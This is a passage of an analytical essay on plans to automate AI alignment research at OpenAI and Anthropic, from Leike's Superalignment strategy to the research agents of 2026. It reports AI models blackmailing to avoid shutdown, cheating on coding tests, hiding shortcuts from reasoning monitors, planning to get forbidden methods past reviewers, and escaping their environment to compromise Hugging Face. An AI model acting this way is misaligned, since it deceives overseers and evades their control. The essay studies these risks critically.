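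This is a problem for Leike's suggestion of repeating experiments. Repetition exposes lucky results, but if copies of one model run every repetition, they may all make the same errors of judgment. A reader made a similar point under his post, adding that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Using models from several developers might help, though models trained on similar data may share many faults.

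Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they grant that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. Nobody has shown how often reviewers miss serious errors in AI-made alignment research, or whether they miss fewer in human work. They propose an experiment that would help, in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and reviewers with AI assistance try to find them.

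### How much of the work needs human judgment

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number goes up. In ordinary experimental science they must also interpret results and choose the next experiment, but people have a good record at this in fields such as biology and physics. He thinks much alignment research is similar, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries most about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and often keep disagreeing.

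He is cautiously optimistic that building Leike's alignment MVP will not take major conceptual advances. If so, people could automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. But he grants that somebody still has to combine the evidence to judge whether the MVP is safe, and that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about this step.

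Cotton-Barratt adds direct alignment work, making a particular AI system more aligned rather than learning how alignment works in general. Chen's agents did something close to this, while Wen's agents did experimental research. In both cases, people had already done the conceptual work of deciding what to measure. The two experiments are therefore strong evidence that agents can find methods once people have chosen a good score, but little evidence about whether agents can choose one. Ladish's first objection still applies, mainly to choosing the score.

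### A system that passes every test

Ladish's other objection concerns deceptive misalignment, in which a system behaves well in training and tests while holding other goals it would act on later. He thought OpenAI might well solve most of language models' visible problems within a few years, declare success, and scale up to an AGI that only appeared aligned. OpenAI had promised to document how its methods succeed or fail, but had not explained how it would notice this failure. Training a model to be more helpful or honest in ordinary use would not show that it was aligned, because a deceptive system would behave the same way.

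He believed researchers could detect such systems with the right interpretability tools, which did not yet exist. He would have felt "a lot better" if OpenAI had said that building these tools was one of the main jobs it intended for its assistants. He also thought people could evaluate progress on interpretability more easily than progress on corrigibility.

Ladish still praised OpenAI for stating its overall approach, naming existential risk as a concern, and being open about the plan's limits. He also thought that a system that only wrote alignment plans would be a huge step forward if some of the plans were truly good and the system was not vastly smarter than people.

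Leike had answered part of the objection in 2022. He had not yet seen a convincing case of a language model developing misaligned goals of this kind. If a model did develop them, he thought developers could detect the bad behavior as it happened and retrain the model, as long as they kept evaluating it after release and could trust their evaluations. This might work for a model that makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but it would work poorly for one that waits until it can do irreversible harm, because the developers would see nothing to correct until then.

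By January 2026 he had more evidence from Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Early in 2025, models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had made him nervous because they lied, cheated on coding tests and, in some scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown. Over the next six months Anthropic's models improved a great deal on the audits, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Anthropic had almost eliminated the blackmail and similar behavior with fairly simple training data.

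The models may have learned to recognize the audits, so Anthropic studied their internal workings to estimate how much this mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, it found and removed training data that had made the model more aware of being tested, and the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall improvement. This is a modest version of what Ladish had asked for, since it used evidence from inside the model to check whether good behavior in tests was real.

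Leike called the audits very imperfect and did not vouch for other companies' models on test awareness. He also wrote that researchers were still "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced.

Another of Chen's experiments suggests caution about audit scores. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with an audit score as its target. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Good behavior may be easy to produce, as Leike believes, or the full training may do a lot that the audit cannot measure.

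Training can also hide misbehavior instead of removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google penalized signs of shortcuts in this reasoning. It published the results in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage that contains the figures.

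The model's mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of them in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

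Taking a shortcut in a training task is different from secretly planning to seize power, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

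AI research agents raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read their agents' work, including the written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most were attempts to get a lucky score by rerunning the same method, but in some the agent wrote out a plan to get a forbidden method past the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. It warns that future models might not.

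## What OpenAI did with the strategy, from the Superalignment team to the research agents of 2026

In March 2023 Ladish asked whether OpenAI would really put its research assistants to work on safety first. A promise the company made that July allows a partial answer. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, announced a team to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align its successors. OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

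This plan was closer to what Ladish wanted than the 2022 version. The team would automate the search for problems inside a model as well as in its behavior. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught the worst kinds of misalignment. The team now called the product an alignment researcher, though Ladish doubted that anyone could build one that wasn't also good at general AI research.

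### Leike's defense and Mowshowitz's objection

Leike took up that doubt on AXRP, where he divided his team's tasks into two groups. Some look like ordinary machine learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and reading the results. He expected the field to automate these whatever his team did. Others are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight or how to make progress in interpretability. His team's job was to automate those, and he thought the gains would be large because the field was still so confused about what to do next.

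Leike also argued that even if automation helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more because far fewer people work on it. That depends on whether each field or each researcher gets the same amount of help. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each field gets the equivalent of 1,000 extra researchers, the alignment workforce grows elevenfold while the capabilities workforce only doubles. But if every researcher gets ten assistants, both grow elevenfold. Leike's argument therefore works only if someone gives alignment more than its usual share of the assistants, and so of the computing power that runs them. The 20% pledge was roughly a promise to provide that larger share.

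Leike wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do 1% of the original work by hand, research can go at most 100 times faster, however fast the machines are. With 90% automated, the limit is 10 times. He thought a system could do this much without long-term goals of its own, because his team could give it small tasks and combine the results. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that deciding what to do after an experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that people could put the broader aims into the instructions and judge each suggestion without waiting years to see how a project turned out. So people would still have to recognize a good research direction, which Ladish thought they often couldn't do.

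In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the commitment of computing power but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is also a human-level capabilities researcher, because alignment draws on general skill and knowledge. The first step would therefore be to build a dangerous system before anyone had solved the alignment problem it was meant to solve. He also doubted that developers could build a system at exactly human level. A weaker system would be of little use, and they might not notice that a stronger one was beyond their ability to align. Flaws would then pass from each AI to the next one it aligned, as in a game of telephone.

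Leike answered on AXRP that AI systems acquire different skills at different times, so the order matters. Being able to deceive people or copy itself out of the company's computers makes a system more dangerous than knowing a lot of facts does. Developers could measure the dangerous skills and compare them with the system's usefulness for alignment research. This is a sensible test, but it makes the plan depend on the useful skills arriving before the dangerous ones.

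### What happened to the 20%

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which made its research harder and harder.

In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that share. OpenAI gave it far less in the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. According to one of these people, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. Five people supported Leike's account and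 said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave the US Senate a similar account under his own name that September. He testified that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

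OpenAI told US senators in a letter in the summer of 2024 that its commitment of computing power had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still keeping that commitment. Altman repeated this in a post that the broadcaster NDTV reproduced. The original announcement partly supports the claim, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. In 2023, Leike had also told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the computing power was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

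But the pledge referred to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The announcement described OpenAI's work on the safety of current products, including misuse and bias, as additional. If the 20% can go to any safety work, OpenAI can meet the pledge without using much of it for the research it announced.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including chips on order, and the company had until July 2027 to use it. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year, the pledged amount would be less than 1% of the total by 2026. One of Wiblin's listeners raised this worry at the time. Leike answered that the fair comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would increase by much more than three times. He was confident that his team could get more computing power if it had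 a good plan for using it.

That confidence was misplaced, which weakens one of Leike's replies to Ladish's worry. He had argued that a company could quickly move computing power to alignment when its techniques proved inadequate. OpenAI could have done so, but by most accounts its executives refused when the alignment team asked. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win such arguments. The dispute was over chips rather than automated researchers, which did not exist yet, but a company also has to decide how to divide those researchers between alignment and other work.

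According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic than most, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. Safety researchers who work beside the people training new models may have more influence on them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". This makes it harder to reserve a tool for alignment, because safety researchers would have to keep it from colleagues who now work with them on the same projects.

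### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

Two years later OpenAI was still pursuing automated research, but under a broader name. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, listed an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals. They argued, as Leike had, that people would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. They also expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

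In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI gave figures on its progress and said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

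At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the typical researcher used more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, so the ratio measures how long agents ran and is weak evidence of how much they achieved.

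People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that their use had grown in every category, especially in technical help and monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few came. But high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

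AI has taken over much of the engineering that alignment shares with the rest of machine learning, which is roughly what Leike predicted for the first of his two groups of tasks. The figures contain little evidence that AI has taken over the choice of what to study. Leike had hoped to automate that choice so that alignment research would benefit more than capabilities research.

OpenAI has not visibly taken either of Ladish's ways out. It presents its planned researcher as a general tool and notes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Ladish saw the same overlap but drew the opposite conclusion. According to its own figures, OpenAI uses its agents throughout its research organization rather than reserving them for alignment, and it says they are meaningfully speeding up its research.

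But it did restrict them for a while. That summer OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its strongest models, the Astra class, went to testing safety and security improvements. This is the best evidence in the post against Ladish's expectation, since a company under heavy commercial pressure held back its best models to work on safeguards.

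The following week is less encouraging. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but other models' share of the same kind of work grew by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by new controls will naturally go to other research, but did not say that much of it went to alignment.

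The same events are also relevant to Mowshowitz's objection. OpenAI's agents could break into another company's systems when they were only at the level of a research intern, well below the human-level researcher in the Superalignment plan. Leike had wanted developers to compare dangerous skills with useful ones, and here a dangerous skill came early. OpenAI contained the problem, but Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

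### Pachocki's warning and the proposed limits

On the day OpenAI published its figures, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer". He expected the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce those standards.

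Parts of his essay read almost like a concession to Ladish. He wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole, citing RLHF and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. He warned that alignment might not outpace general ability by enough. He also said that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Ladish had worried mainly about product incentives, but competition between labs pushes a company in the same direction.

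Pachocki still thinks automated research should be part of the answer. He says OpenAI gives less priority to improving its models' mathematics because automated AI and alignment research are more urgent. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. But he reports that reading a model's reasoning, OpenAI's main way of checking its alignment methods, is becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to correct those messages during training.

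In November he proposed a way to slow down. As Kaplan describes it, labs would adopt the same limits on how capable their models may become, and no lab would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives each successive piece of text a probability p, its loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely options. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. A limit on loss alone would be easy to game and would push labs to do more reinforcement learning instead.

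Limits of this kind fit Ladish's argument better than a rule about how to use an assistant. If the same system can do both kinds of research, capping its capabilities directly slows the dangerous kind. But the scheme needs a good test of whether a lab can monitor its models, and Pachocki's own account suggests that this is getting harder.

### How much the agents sped up

To support his proposal, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

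Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% a year afterward.

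The change began too early for the research agents to explain its start. Much of the research behind a model released in early 2026 must date from 2025, and OpenAI's typical researcher was still making only modest use of agents when 2026 began. Agents may well have contributed to the later models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. Brockman had described that month's model in similar terms. gw presents this as the explanation that others need to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right. It fits the dates better than a sudden gain from agents does, and if it is correct, some of the fast progress will stop once OpenAI has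 caught up.

OpenAI is cautious about its own figures for similar reasons. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures, because the tasks that AI can't do will take up more of people's time.

There is less evidence for alignment. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credits advances that OpenAI had been working on for a long time, probably since before its agents were very useful. The company's September figures do not separate alignment from other research, so they don't show how much of the 3.1 agent-workdays alignment researchers used.
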